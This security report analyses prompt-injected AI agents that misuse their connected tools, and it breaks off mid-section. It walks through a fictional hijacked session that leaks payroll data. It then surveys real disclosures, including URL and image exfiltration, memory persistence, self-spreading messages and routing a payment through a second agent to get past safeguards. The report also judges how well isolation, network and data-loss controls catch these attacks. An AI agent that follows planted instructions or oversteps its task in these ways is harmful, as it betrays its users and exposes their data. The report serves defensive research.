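# Prompt-injected agents that misuse their connected tools: why isolation and permissions miss it, and how behavioural monitoring could detect it

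## How a tool-using agent works and how planted text can steer it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until it has finished the task. Companies connect agents to document stores, mailboxes and messaging services so that a user can ask for a summary of a contract or a reply to a client, and the agent will fetch the documents and send the messages.

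An outsider can use these same connections to plant instructions where the agent will read them, such as in a shared file or an incoming email. An agent that follows those instructions uses its own permitted tools for the outsider's purpose. This is called tool-interaction manipulation. The agent does not have to break out of its isolated environment or contact a host that the network rules forbid, so controls on those boundaries can miss the whole attack.

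### The loop and where it runs

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, usually called the framework or harness, turns that text into action. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gives the cycle in brief: the model emits a structured call, the framework executes it, and the result goes into the context for the next step. In more detail, and with the place where each part runs:

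1. The user makes a request, say for a list of the open points in a contract. The framework puts it into the model's context, which is all the text that the model receives at one time. The context also holds the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The framework sends the context to the model, which usually runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call: the name of a tool plus its arguments, for instance "search documents" with the contract's name as the search term.
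3. The framework reads the tool call and executes it. The framework is ordinary software. It may run on the user's own machine, in a hosted service, or in a container, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and system resources a program can reach.
4. The tool takes effect. A shell command takes effect inside the container. A document search goes out as a request to the document store, and the search itself happens on that company's servers.
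5. The framework appends the result to the context and sends the whole, now longer, back to the model for the next choice.

The model accesses the mailbox only indirectly. It writes a request naming a tool, and other software with the right credentials carries out the request, often on a machine that neither the user nor the agent's operator controls.

The context is also the model's only source of information about the session, and it grows as the session goes on. Unless the framework trims old results, a document fetched in the second tool call is still in the context at the tenth. Planted text can therefore take effect long after the agent fetched it.

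Some frameworks let the model issue several tool calls in one batch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked agents built on OpenAI's and Google's frameworks and found that the agents frequently carried out a harmful action and only then refused to do it. They suspect batching is the cause, because it gives the model less chance to think about the consequences of each call. A refusal in the agent's final message therefore doesn't show that the agent took no harmful action.

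### Connectors, tokens and scopes

A connector is a tool that gives the agent access to an outside service using the credentials of a user or a service account. Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in late 2024. To offer a service to agents, a developer writes an MCP server, a program that supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a format for its arguments. The framework fetches the list, puts it into the model's context and forwards the model's calls to the server, which translates them into requests to the service. The server may run on the same machine as the agent or on a remote one.

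The standard saves developers from writing a separate integration for every pair of agent and service. It also makes it easy to combine tools that weren't designed to work together. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this is dangerous because many of these tools can reach private data, many can reach places where a stranger can leave text, and often a single tool can do both.

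The service behind a connector must establish whose authority a request carries. When a user connects a mailbox, the mail service typically asks the user to approve the connection and then issues an access token, a string of characters that the connector attaches to each later request. The token's scopes define which operations it permits; one scope may cover reading messages and another sending them. On each request, the service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation. It does not receive the user's original request or the document the agent has just read, so it cannot determine why the agent made the request.

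### Instructions inside the data

Rashidi credits Greshake and colleagues with defining indirect prompt injection in 2023 as an attack in which malicious instructions reach the model through material it retrieves rather than through the user's message. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, an attacker writes text into a document, an email or a web page, and a user with no ill intent asks the agent for something that leads it to fetch that item. The framework appends the item to the context as a tool result, and the model's next tool call serves the attacker. The attacker needs only a place to write that the agent will later read, not an account on the agent's system or a stolen password.

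A model can follow an instruction in a document because, as Willison puts it, everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Providers mark where the user's turn and each tool result begin, and they train their models to give the user's words more weight. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and the extra weight comes only from training, with no separate mechanism to enforce it.

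Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never parses the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it processes a contract and a user's request about that contract in the same way.

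Even a clean separation would not solve the whole problem, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads, such as by working through a to-do list or answering the question in an email. One of the scenarios Chen and colleagues built relies on this. It spreads the attack over entries in several connected services. Each entry looks like an ordinary chore, but together they lead the agent to pay the attacker.

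In computer security, a program in this position is called a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone induces it to use that authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the standard case in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to change those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The user did not have to tamper with the compiler or steal its permissions. The agent with a mailbox token is in the same position, except that a sentence in a document can be enough to misdirect it.

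When does this put data at risk of theft? Willison names three conditions that have to hold together:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- it can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

The third condition is easy to meet, because even a tool that loads an image from a web address or offers the user a link to click can pass information out. A mailbox connector with permission to read and send meets all three conditions by itself, since the mailbox holds private correspondence, strangers can write to it, and the connector can send messages. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely, which is sound but rules out much of what people want such agents to do. His conditions also cover only theft. An attacker who wants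 files deleted or an order cancelled doesn't need the outward channel, only untrusted content and a tool that can make the change.

### How often it still works

A session is hijacked when the agent acts on planted instructions. An attempt that the agent ignores does no harm. Developers now publish how often their test attacks succeed in hijacking the agent.

An injection attempt can fail because the agent reads the planted text and resists it, or because the agent finishes the task without reading it. A success rate alone does not separate the two, so Rashidi counted them separately in an experiment with twenty scenarios. With the text in the first tool's result, the agent followed it in twelve cases, resisted in six and never reached it in two. With the text in the second tool's result, it followed in four, resisted in three and never reached it in thirteen. Most of the apparent gain in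 safety came from the agent stopping before it reached the text. The distinction still applies to current agents, but the rates do not, because the model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old.

Much of the evidence on the models of 2026 comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Gray Swan turns the attacks it collects into a benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the model, with its safeguards on, against a version containing 1,810 attacks from this year's competitions. The attacks are fixed, so they do not adapt to the model being tested. Anthropic also reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Schneier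 (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trains to find injections. OpenAI's card does not state whether GPT-Red could revise its attacks in response to what Astra did. The *FrontierBreach* figures come from PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks it had generalised from real ones. It reports "k = 5", which presumably means five runs of each case.

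| Model | Test | Reported by | Attempts | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Schneier, quoting Anthropic | 1 | Collected attacks | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Schneier, quoting Anthropic | 15 | Collected attacks | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | OpenAI | 15 | Collected attacks | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | OpenAI | Average per query | Automated; adaptation not specified | 0.21% |
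| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | PromptArmor | k = 5 | Generalised from real attacks | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | PromptArmor | k = 5 | Generalised from real attacks | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | PromptArmor | k = 5 | Generalised from real attacks | 10.0% (±4.2) |

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send many emails. If every attempt had the same independent chance q of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − q)^k. For Opus 5, with q = 0.2% and k = 15, this gives about 3.0%, somewhat above the 2.0% that Anthropic measured.

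An older result shows the gap more clearly. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 99% by the twenty-fifth. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some situations and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. A low average can therefore hide a few tasks on which the agent is easy to hijack, and a patient attacker will look for those tasks.

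The table can't reliably rank the models, because the two companies evidently ran the Gray Swan benchmark differently. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable. In FrontierBreach the order of those two reverses, though the error margins overlap. Within each company's test, results did improve from one generation to the next. OpenAI measured a drop from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, and Anthropic measured one from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which it has since released, puts that model level with Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

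The larger doubt is whether the table's figures would hold against attackers who adapt. GPT-Red can adapt as a human tester does, by watching the response to each attempt and trying again. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios outside its training set, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. GPT-5.1 is now an old model, and OpenAI has trained every release since GPT-5.3 on GPT-Red's attacks. But this means Astra's 0.21% comes from a kind of attacker it was trained against. Even with fifteen independent tries at that rate, the total is about 3.1%, well under the 8.5% that Gray Swan's collected attacks achieved. None of the table's figures comes from an outside attacker known to have adapted to the model under test, so they are better read as a lower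 bound than as an estimate of what a determined adversary could do.

Safeguards around the model also lower the success rate. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but it is still compatible with a true rate of about 2% of scenarios, and it may not hold for agents working in a mailbox. All of these rates come from test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's figures do not give the probability of a breach in production, which also depends on how often anyone attempts an attack.

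Chen and colleagues ran the test closest to the agents considered here. They built working copies of Gmail, Slack and some fifty other environments, which agents reached through the same kind of MCP tools as the originals. An automated attacker refined each attack against a stand-in agent, and a program then checked the state of the simulated service to see whether the harm had occurred. Indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents on Google's framework, and attacks on Claude Code, the most robust agent in the study, succeeded more than 25% of the time. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded, and today's rates may well be much lower. Agents were markedly easier to hijack in mail, messaging and calendars, the services that companies most want to connect, than in payment and shopping environments, and this pattern may last longer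 than the rates.

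## Tracing a hijack through connected tools

The fictional session below follows a hijack from the user's request to the loss of the data, showing the steps that a success rate leaves out. Later sections refer to its calls by number.

### Seven calls

A hypothetical company gives its staff an assistant that runs in a container. Egress control, a network rule that restricts which outside hosts a program may contact, lets the container reach only the model provider, the company's document store and its messaging service. The assistant has two connectors, one for searching and reading documents and one for posting messages. Each connector uses an access token belonging to the employee using the assistant.

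The user in this session is an operations manager whose job involves both suppliers and salaries, so she is allowed to read the supplier files and the payroll sheet. She asks the agent to summarise the supplier proposals and post the summary to #procurement, a channel for her colleagues. Proposal B came from an outsider who put text in it for the agent to find, and a colleague filed it in the document store like any other bid. The outsider can also read a channel that the company shares with an outside firm, as companies that work together often do.

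| Call | Credential used | Where the data went | What the call does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. search_docs "supplier proposals" | Manager's document token | Titles, from the store into the context | Serves the request |
| 2. read_doc, proposal A | Manager's document token | Proposal A, into the context | Serves the request |
| 3. read_doc, proposal B | Manager's document token | Proposal B and the planted text, into the context | Serves the request, but brings in the planted text |
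| 4. search_docs "payroll" | Manager's document token | Titles, into the context | Serves the attacker; the session is now hijacked |
| 5. read_doc, payroll sheet | Manager's document token | Salaries, into the context | Serves the attacker; no outsider has the data yet |
| 6. post_message to the shared channel | Manager's messaging token | Salaries, to the messaging service, where the outside firm can read them | Serves the attacker; first call at which harm is certain |
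| 7. post_message to #procurement | Manager's messaging token | Summary, to the messaging service, where colleagues can read it | Serves the request |

The salaries also reach the model provider's servers after call 5, as part of the context. The company accepted this when it chose the provider, and its network rules allow it.

The hijack begins with call 4, because after call 3 the agent could still have ignored the planted text. Someone watching could not yet be certain of the hijack, since a search for "payroll" might be sensible background research if one of the suppliers sold payroll software. Call 5 is harder to explain, but the salaries are still only with services that the company trusts, and the company would lose nothing if the session stopped there. Call 6 exposes the salaries to outsiders, and deleting the message afterwards does not help if someone has already read it. To prevent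 the theft, a defence has to act before the framework executes call 6.

The agent cannot send calls 4, 5 and 6 in one batch, because it needs the search result from call 4 to know which document to open and the contents from call 5 before it can post them. The framework therefore regains control twice between the hijack and the harm.

Call 7 gives the manager the summary she asked for, and nothing in it points to payroll. The only evidence left is an entry in the document store's log and a message under her name in a channel she may seldom open. From call 4 to call 6, the agent was a confused deputy, using her valid tokens to act for someone else.

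### The same pattern in commercial products

Security researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on several products. The closest to the fictional session uses a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant that the security company Miggo made public in January 2026. As The Hacker News reports, the attacker sends the target a calendar invitation with planted text in its description. The text has no effect until the user asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday, and Gemini reads the invitation along with the rest of the calendar. Gemini then writes a summary of the user's private meetings into the description of a new event and gives the user a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event.

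Reading the invitation matches call 3, creating the event matches call 6, and the harmless reply matches call 7. Calls 4 and 5 have hardly any counterpart, because Gemini had good reason to look at the day's meetings anyway. Creating the event is the only step clearly out of place, and once the event exists, the attacker may already be able to read the data. The planted text, the private data and the means of exposing it were all in the calendar, so nothing had to leave Google's service. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) attributes the flaw to Gemini's deep integration with the calendar, where it reads event titles, descriptions, attendees and times to answer routine questions. Google has since fixed the flaw.

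Other attacks send the data to a server that the attacker controls. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes one on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers material for reports. The user connects it to Gmail and the web and asks for research on the day's emails. The agent reads a message from the personnel department containing an employee's name and address, and an email from the attacker. It then uses its browsing tool to open a page on the attacker's server, with the employee's details in the web address. Because the tool runs on OpenAI's servers, the employer's web gateway and the monitoring software on the user's laptop have no traffic to inspect.

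Deep Research refused the first versions of the planted text, which plainly asked it to send personal data to an outside address. The researchers kept revising the text, using the parts of its reasoning that the agent displayed, until the attack worked every time in repeated tests. Radware does not say how many tests it ran, so the 100% success rate is hard to weigh, though it does come from testers who adapted after each failure.

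OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the fix stopped ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it opens, so the agent could no longer add stolen data to them. On 26 September, Radware reported an attack that got data out without altering any address. Bugcrowd, which receives vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced it within days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* describes the remedy as a limit on which links from emails the agent may open. Both fixes blocked a way of getting data out, but planted text could still steer the agent, which is why the first fix lasted less than two months.

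ZombieAgent also showed that a hijack can outlast a session. In one demonstration, a user gives ChatGPT a file with planted text, and ChatGPT stores the attacker's instructions in the memory it carries from one chat to the next. From then on, it carries out the attacker's step before it answers each message, even in a new chat. The trace of the later session, the ordered record of its tool calls with arguments and results, would not include the file that started the hijack. That file would be in the trace of an earlier session, perhaps weeks before. In another demonstration, the agent collects email addresses from the inbox and passes them to the attacker's server, which emails the same planted text to each one. The researchers also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, an attack that did not require any data to leave.

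*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an older attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's mailbox, files and Teams chats. The attack needed no tool that can take actions, and it was "zero-click" because the user did nothing beyond ordinary use. The attacker sends the user an email. When a later question leads Copilot to retrieve that email, Copilot places sensitive text from its context in the address of an image in its answer, and the user's browser fetches the image automatically. The request goes to a Microsoft address that the browser's rules allow, and Microsoft's server passes it on to the attacker. A record of tool calls alone would show Copilot reading the data but not the theft, because the data left through the final answer.

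Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model draw on unrelated trusted data. On this view, an email from outside the company should not influence what happens to internal documents. The seven calls fit this description well, because Proposal B, which an outsider wrote, determines what the agent does with the payroll sheet, which the outsider has no right to read.

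Ravia also presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack on a language-model application that adversaries could weaponise. Willison (2025) instead described it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives EchoLeak's severity as 9.3 out of 10, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025, four months after learning of the flaw.

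Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* recounts a test that the security company Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. The researchers asked the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to sign up for a newsletter. Text planted in the sign-up page made the agent open the user's logged-in WhatsApp session and send every contact an invitation to sign up too, so the attack could spread from one user to the next. Zenity did not break WhatsApp's encryption or exploit a flaw in the service, which received ordinary messages from a user with a valid login.

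The same researchers got Atlas to fill a shopping basket on Amazon, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from paying. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did so without any planted text. A limit on one agent may therefore achieve little if that agent can ask another with different limits to act for it. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened Atlas's protections. The researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the browser agents they tested.

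### Other ways in, and the boundaries that failed

An attacker can misuse connectors without planting anything in a document. Two of the 2026 cases began with a link that the victim clicked. Varonis, a data security company, found that a link could place text directly into a chat with Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Rovo could read company documents and connected services such as Slack and Google Workspace, and that its research agent could browse any website. In a single run, Rovo could fetch internal material and post it publicly, and the audit trail resembled ordinary research.

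The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) describes how Zenity used the other link to make OpenAI's Agent Builder create a new agent in the victim's account. The builder attached every connector the employee had already authorised, switched off the approval prompts and scheduled the agent to run every hour. On each run, the agent looked for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results, using the same mailbox connector to receive instructions and send out data. No employee ever asked this agent for anything, so its sessions contained no genuine request to compare its actions against.

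Neither case began as an indirect injection, because the first instructions came through the link. An attack using a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, would not begin as one either. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports Manifold Security's finding that another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude read Gmail, Google Docs and the calendar. But once the agent starts work, the tool calls in all three cases resemble those of a hijacked session, so a defender who watches tool use may catch them too.

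In all of these cases, any agent that had an isolated environment stayed inside it. In September 2026 Check Point, another security company, published an attack that carried data between isolated environments. ChatGPT runs code in containers, and the containers of different accounts cannot contact one another, but they could all reach an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages. Check Point found that a note written there from one account could be read from another, as TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports. The attacker left instructions on that service and used a prompt or a shared conversation to direct the victim's agent to them. The agent then read the victim's mail through the Gmail connector and left the results where the attacker could collect them.

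The theft still depended on a permitted connector and the victim's authority. Better isolation would have closed the exit that Check Point used, but the agent would still have had access to the mail and followed the instructions. The victim received a normal answer. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*, a Finnish account of the research, reports that the only visible sign was a small notice that ChatGPT had "Talked to Gmail". OpenAI took the shared service out of use.

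Salt Labs found a different kind of failure in Manus, an agent covered by Meta's bug bounty programme. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how text in an email ended up running as code in the agent's server environment. Manus warned its owner only after the code had run. The demonstration did not show the code escaping that environment. The attack is closer to a conventional software attack than to the seven calls, because it runs a new program that software watching processes in a container could detect, whereas the seven calls run none.

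| Case | Reported by | Whose authority the agent used | Where the data or action ended | Did it cross an isolation boundary? | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ravia | User's access to mail and files | Attacker's server, through the user's browser | No | Finished the patch in May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | Radware | User's Gmail connection | Attacker's server, from OpenAI's cloud | No | Fixed it in early August 2025 |
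| ZombieAgent | Radware | User's connected services | Attacker's server, from OpenAI's cloud | No | Fixed it on 16 December 2025 |
| Gemini calendar flaw | The Hacker News | User's calendar access | A new event, often visible to the attacker | No | Fixed it after disclosure |
| AgentForger | The Hacker News | Employee's existing connectors | Attacker's mailbox | No | Fixed it by 8 June 2026 |
| RovoBlast | Infosecurity Magazine | User's logged-in session | The public web | No | Fixed it after disclosure |
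| Atlas and WhatsApp | Gulf News | User's logged-in session | Messages to all contacts | No container, but the agent acted across sites that browsers keep apart | Strengthened protections in 2026 |
| Check Point's ChatGPT attack | TechRadar | User's Gmail connection | Attacker's ChatGPT session | Yes, between accounts' containers | Shut the shared service |
| Manus | TechRadar | The agent's own ability to run code | Agent's server environment | Email text became running code; no escape shown | Patched it |

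Most of those who found these flaws sell protection for AI agents, so they have a reason to overstate the danger. In its account of ShadowLeak, Radware recommends continuously monitoring an agent's behaviour against the user's goals, and also invites readers to try its own product. The affected vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws existed, but much weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed against an ordinary user, because the researchers chose the account, the request and the planted text.

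### What attackers are known to have done

All nine cases in the table are demonstrations. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in the title of their case study, *EchoLeak*, but "real-world" here means that it worked on a live product. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the exploit affected no customers.

The closest thing to a hijack in the wild involves a coding agent. In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding a planted instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* explains that coding agents look for files with that name and follow the instructions in them. This file told the agent to install malware and steal session tokens. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage and later reproduced the behaviour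 with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It doesn't know how the file got there but assumes it came from a compromised website. The attack needed an agent with access to the user's machine, and it resulted in malware, which ordinary security software has some chance of finding.

A state-aligned group has also used planted text, but to disrupt AI tools rather than to use their access against their owners. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reported that the group had put such text in a malicious script to make AI code-analysis tools fail.

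Criminals are at least preparing to use indirect injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports the security company Proofpoint's finding that sellers on closed forums now develop, refine and advertise tools for it, some of them by subscription. Bitsight, which tracks threats for companies, followed sixteen underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and MCP together rose 67% in that time, against 45% for AI-related discussion as a whole, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026).

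The 67% figure is a poor measure of attacks because it combines three subjects and counts discussion. Many of the posts are about criminals using agents as their own tools. One seller offered an agent that scans targets using stolen API keys, and another forum member used a browser agent to break into a company's Notion account. The same research describes more than 800 fraudulent code repositories that posed as agent skills or MCP servers to spread malware. These repositories endanger people who install connectors, but the software itself causes the harm, so no one needs to steer the agent with text.

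In 2026, agents under test broke into outside systems, as in the July attack on Hugging Face that METR investigated. These break-ins are a separate problem, because no outsider had planted text to steer the agents.

None of these reports documents a criminal stealing a company's data by steering its agent through permitted connectors. Such thefts may still be rare, since attackers who can already use phishing and stolen passwords may see little need for a new method. Victims may also fail to notice them. ShadowLeak left no trace on the employer's network, RovoBlast's audit trail looked like research, and the fictional manager received the summary she wanted. Companies that do find such a theft have little reason to publish it.

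The opportunity to hijack agents is growing. In a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo, which TechRadar quotes, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 31% to messaging apps and 29% to cloud storage. The demonstrations and forum counts don't establish the base rate, the share of all sessions that are hijacked, so a defender who needs it will have to assume a range.

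## What container and network controls see of the attack

The fictional company ran its assistant in a container and limited the hosts it could contact, but the salaries still reached the outside firm. Neither control malfunctioned. Each checks programs, files or hosts, and all seven calls passed those checks.

The table is based on the setup that most favours the defender, though many products work differently. In this setup, the framework and both connectors run inside the container, and every request leaves through the container's network connection.

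| Control | Question it decides | What it reads | Verdict on calls 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process and file isolation | May this program open this file or affect that process? | Process, file path, read or write | Allows all |
| System-call filter | May this program ask the operating system for this kind of operation? | Type of operation, some numeric arguments | Allows all |
| Micro virtual machine | Can code inside reach the host's operating system? | Requests to a virtual disk and network card | Allows all |
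| Name-resolution filter | May this program look up this host's address? | Host name | Allows all |
| Host allowlist | May this program connect to this host? | Host name, port | Allows all |
| Decrypting proxy | Does this request break one of the company's rules? | Method, web address, token, message | Allows all, unless a rule covers the channel or the text |
| Data-loss-prevention scanning | Does this content look like data that must not leave? | Text and attachments | May stop call 6, if it recognises the salaries |

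### Controls on the machine

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a typical form of process and file isolation. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap gives each shell command a restricted view of the file system, and on macOS Apple's Seatbelt framework does the same. By default, a command can write only to the working directory and a temporary directory, but it can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, unless someone blocks access.

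Even the strictest file rule would not affect call 5, because the payroll sheet is never a file on the container's disk. It arrives as the response to a web request, and the framework places it in the model's context.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools and any local MCP servers run outside it, under other rules or with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default, and if it cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless an administrator has changed that setting. A company can instead put the whole program in a container, as the fictional company did.

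A system-call filter works one level lower. To open a file, start another process or send data over a network, a program has to make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Claude Code can use a Linux filter called seccomp to block one kind of connection between programs on the same machine, through which a command could get a service outside the sandbox to act for it. Calls 1 to 7 all produce the same few system calls for sending and receiving data. The framework has normally encrypted the data by then, so even a filter that examined it could not read the channel name or the salary.

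Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let hostile code escape. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the staff who attack the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, therefore recommends giving the agent its own kernel with a micro virtual machine or something similar. It rates gVisor, which handles system calls in a separate kernel running as an ordinary program, as better than sharing the host's kernel but possibly weaker than full virtualisation. The choice makes no difference for the seven calls, because the requests still leave, through a virtual network card instead of a real one.

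*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides isolation into host, network and tooling axes. The controls described so far belong to the host axis. The tooling axis restricts which tools the model may use. Such a restriction would have affected the theft, because the agent could not have made call 6 without the messaging tool, but it also could not have posted the manager's summary.

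### Controls on the network

A proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through, usually enforces the host allowlist. Claude Code runs its proxy outside the sandbox, and sandboxed commands can reach the network only through it. The proxy checks the requested host name against the list. By default it does not decrypt TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, so it cannot read the token or the message. Calls 1 to 5 go to the document store, and calls 6 and 7 go to the messaging service. The company had to put both services on the list because the assistant needs them to work.

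Docker describes the same limit in the network policies of its agent sandboxes. It warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com also allows everything users have put there, which gives an agent a way to pass data out. A messaging service is also a broad domain, because many organisations share one host.

Name-resolution filtering works earlier, when a program asks a DNS server for a host name's numeric address. NVIDIA recommends restricting agents to trusted DNS servers because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. Claude Code's proxy also checks the answer and refuses a permitted name that resolves only to local addresses, such as the one where cloud machines fetch information about themselves. Call 6 would cause at most a lookup of the messaging service's name. Call 7 might cause none, since the framework can reuse the earlier answer, so this filter receives even less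 information than the allowlist.

Some proxies also filter by method, the part of a web request that specifies the type of operation. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode for OpenAI's command-line coding agent that allows only reading methods such as GET and blocks POST, PUT and DELETE on every host. Applied to the connectors, this mode would block call 6 and also call 7, the post the manager asked for. It could also block the document searches, because frameworks normally send tool calls to a remote MCP server as POST requests even when the tool only reads.

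A proxy that can decrypt traffic can inspect much more of it. The proxy holds a certificate that the company has configured the container to trust, so it can end the container's encrypted connection, read the request and open a second encrypted connection to the service. The next table shows what the proxy would find if the company used Slack, based on *chat.postMessage method*, Slack's developer documentation for posting a message.

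| Part of the request | Call 6 | Call 7 | Readable without decryption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | slack.com | slack.com | Yes |
| Method | POST | POST | No |
| Path | /api/chat.postMessage | /api/chat.postMessage | No |
| Token | Manager's | Manager's | No |
| Channel, in the body | Identifier of the shared channel | Identifier of #procurement | No |
| Text, in the body | Salaries | Summary of the proposals | No |

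The two requests also differ in time and size, but either message could be the longer one. The meaningful differences are the destination channel and the message text, which are both in the encrypted body. Even after decryption, the channel may appear only as an encoded identifier, which doesn't show that an outside firm reads it.

Decrypting traffic does not by itself stop an attack. Claude Code has an experimental setting that makes its proxy decrypt traffic to protect credentials, but Anthropic says it adds no content filtering. The sandboxed command can't leak the real token because it holds only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces on requests to approved hosts. However, a hijacked agent doesn't need to know the token as long as other software attaches it to the agent's requests. To filter content, a company using Claude Code has to supply its own proxy, and Claude Code's host lists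 then no longer apply to traffic that goes through that proxy.

Data-loss-prevention (DLP) software is the usual tool for filtering content. It searches outgoing text for confidentiality labels, passages that match a protected file, and patterns such as card numbers. Of the controls in the first table, it has the best chance of stopping call 6. If the company has registered the payroll sheet as a protected file and the agent copies rows from it into the message, the scanner can block the post without detecting the prompt injection. It may miss the data if the agent rewords the text.

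Stolen data is harder for a scanner to detect when it resembles the data that the task needs. The outsider who wrote Proposal B might want a rival's prices instead of the company's salaries. The agent would then post Proposal A to the shared channel in call 6 and a summary containing the same prices to #procurement in call 7. A scanner that checks only the text would have to block both messages or neither, because only its destination makes the first message a theft.

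### Where a connector's traffic leaves from

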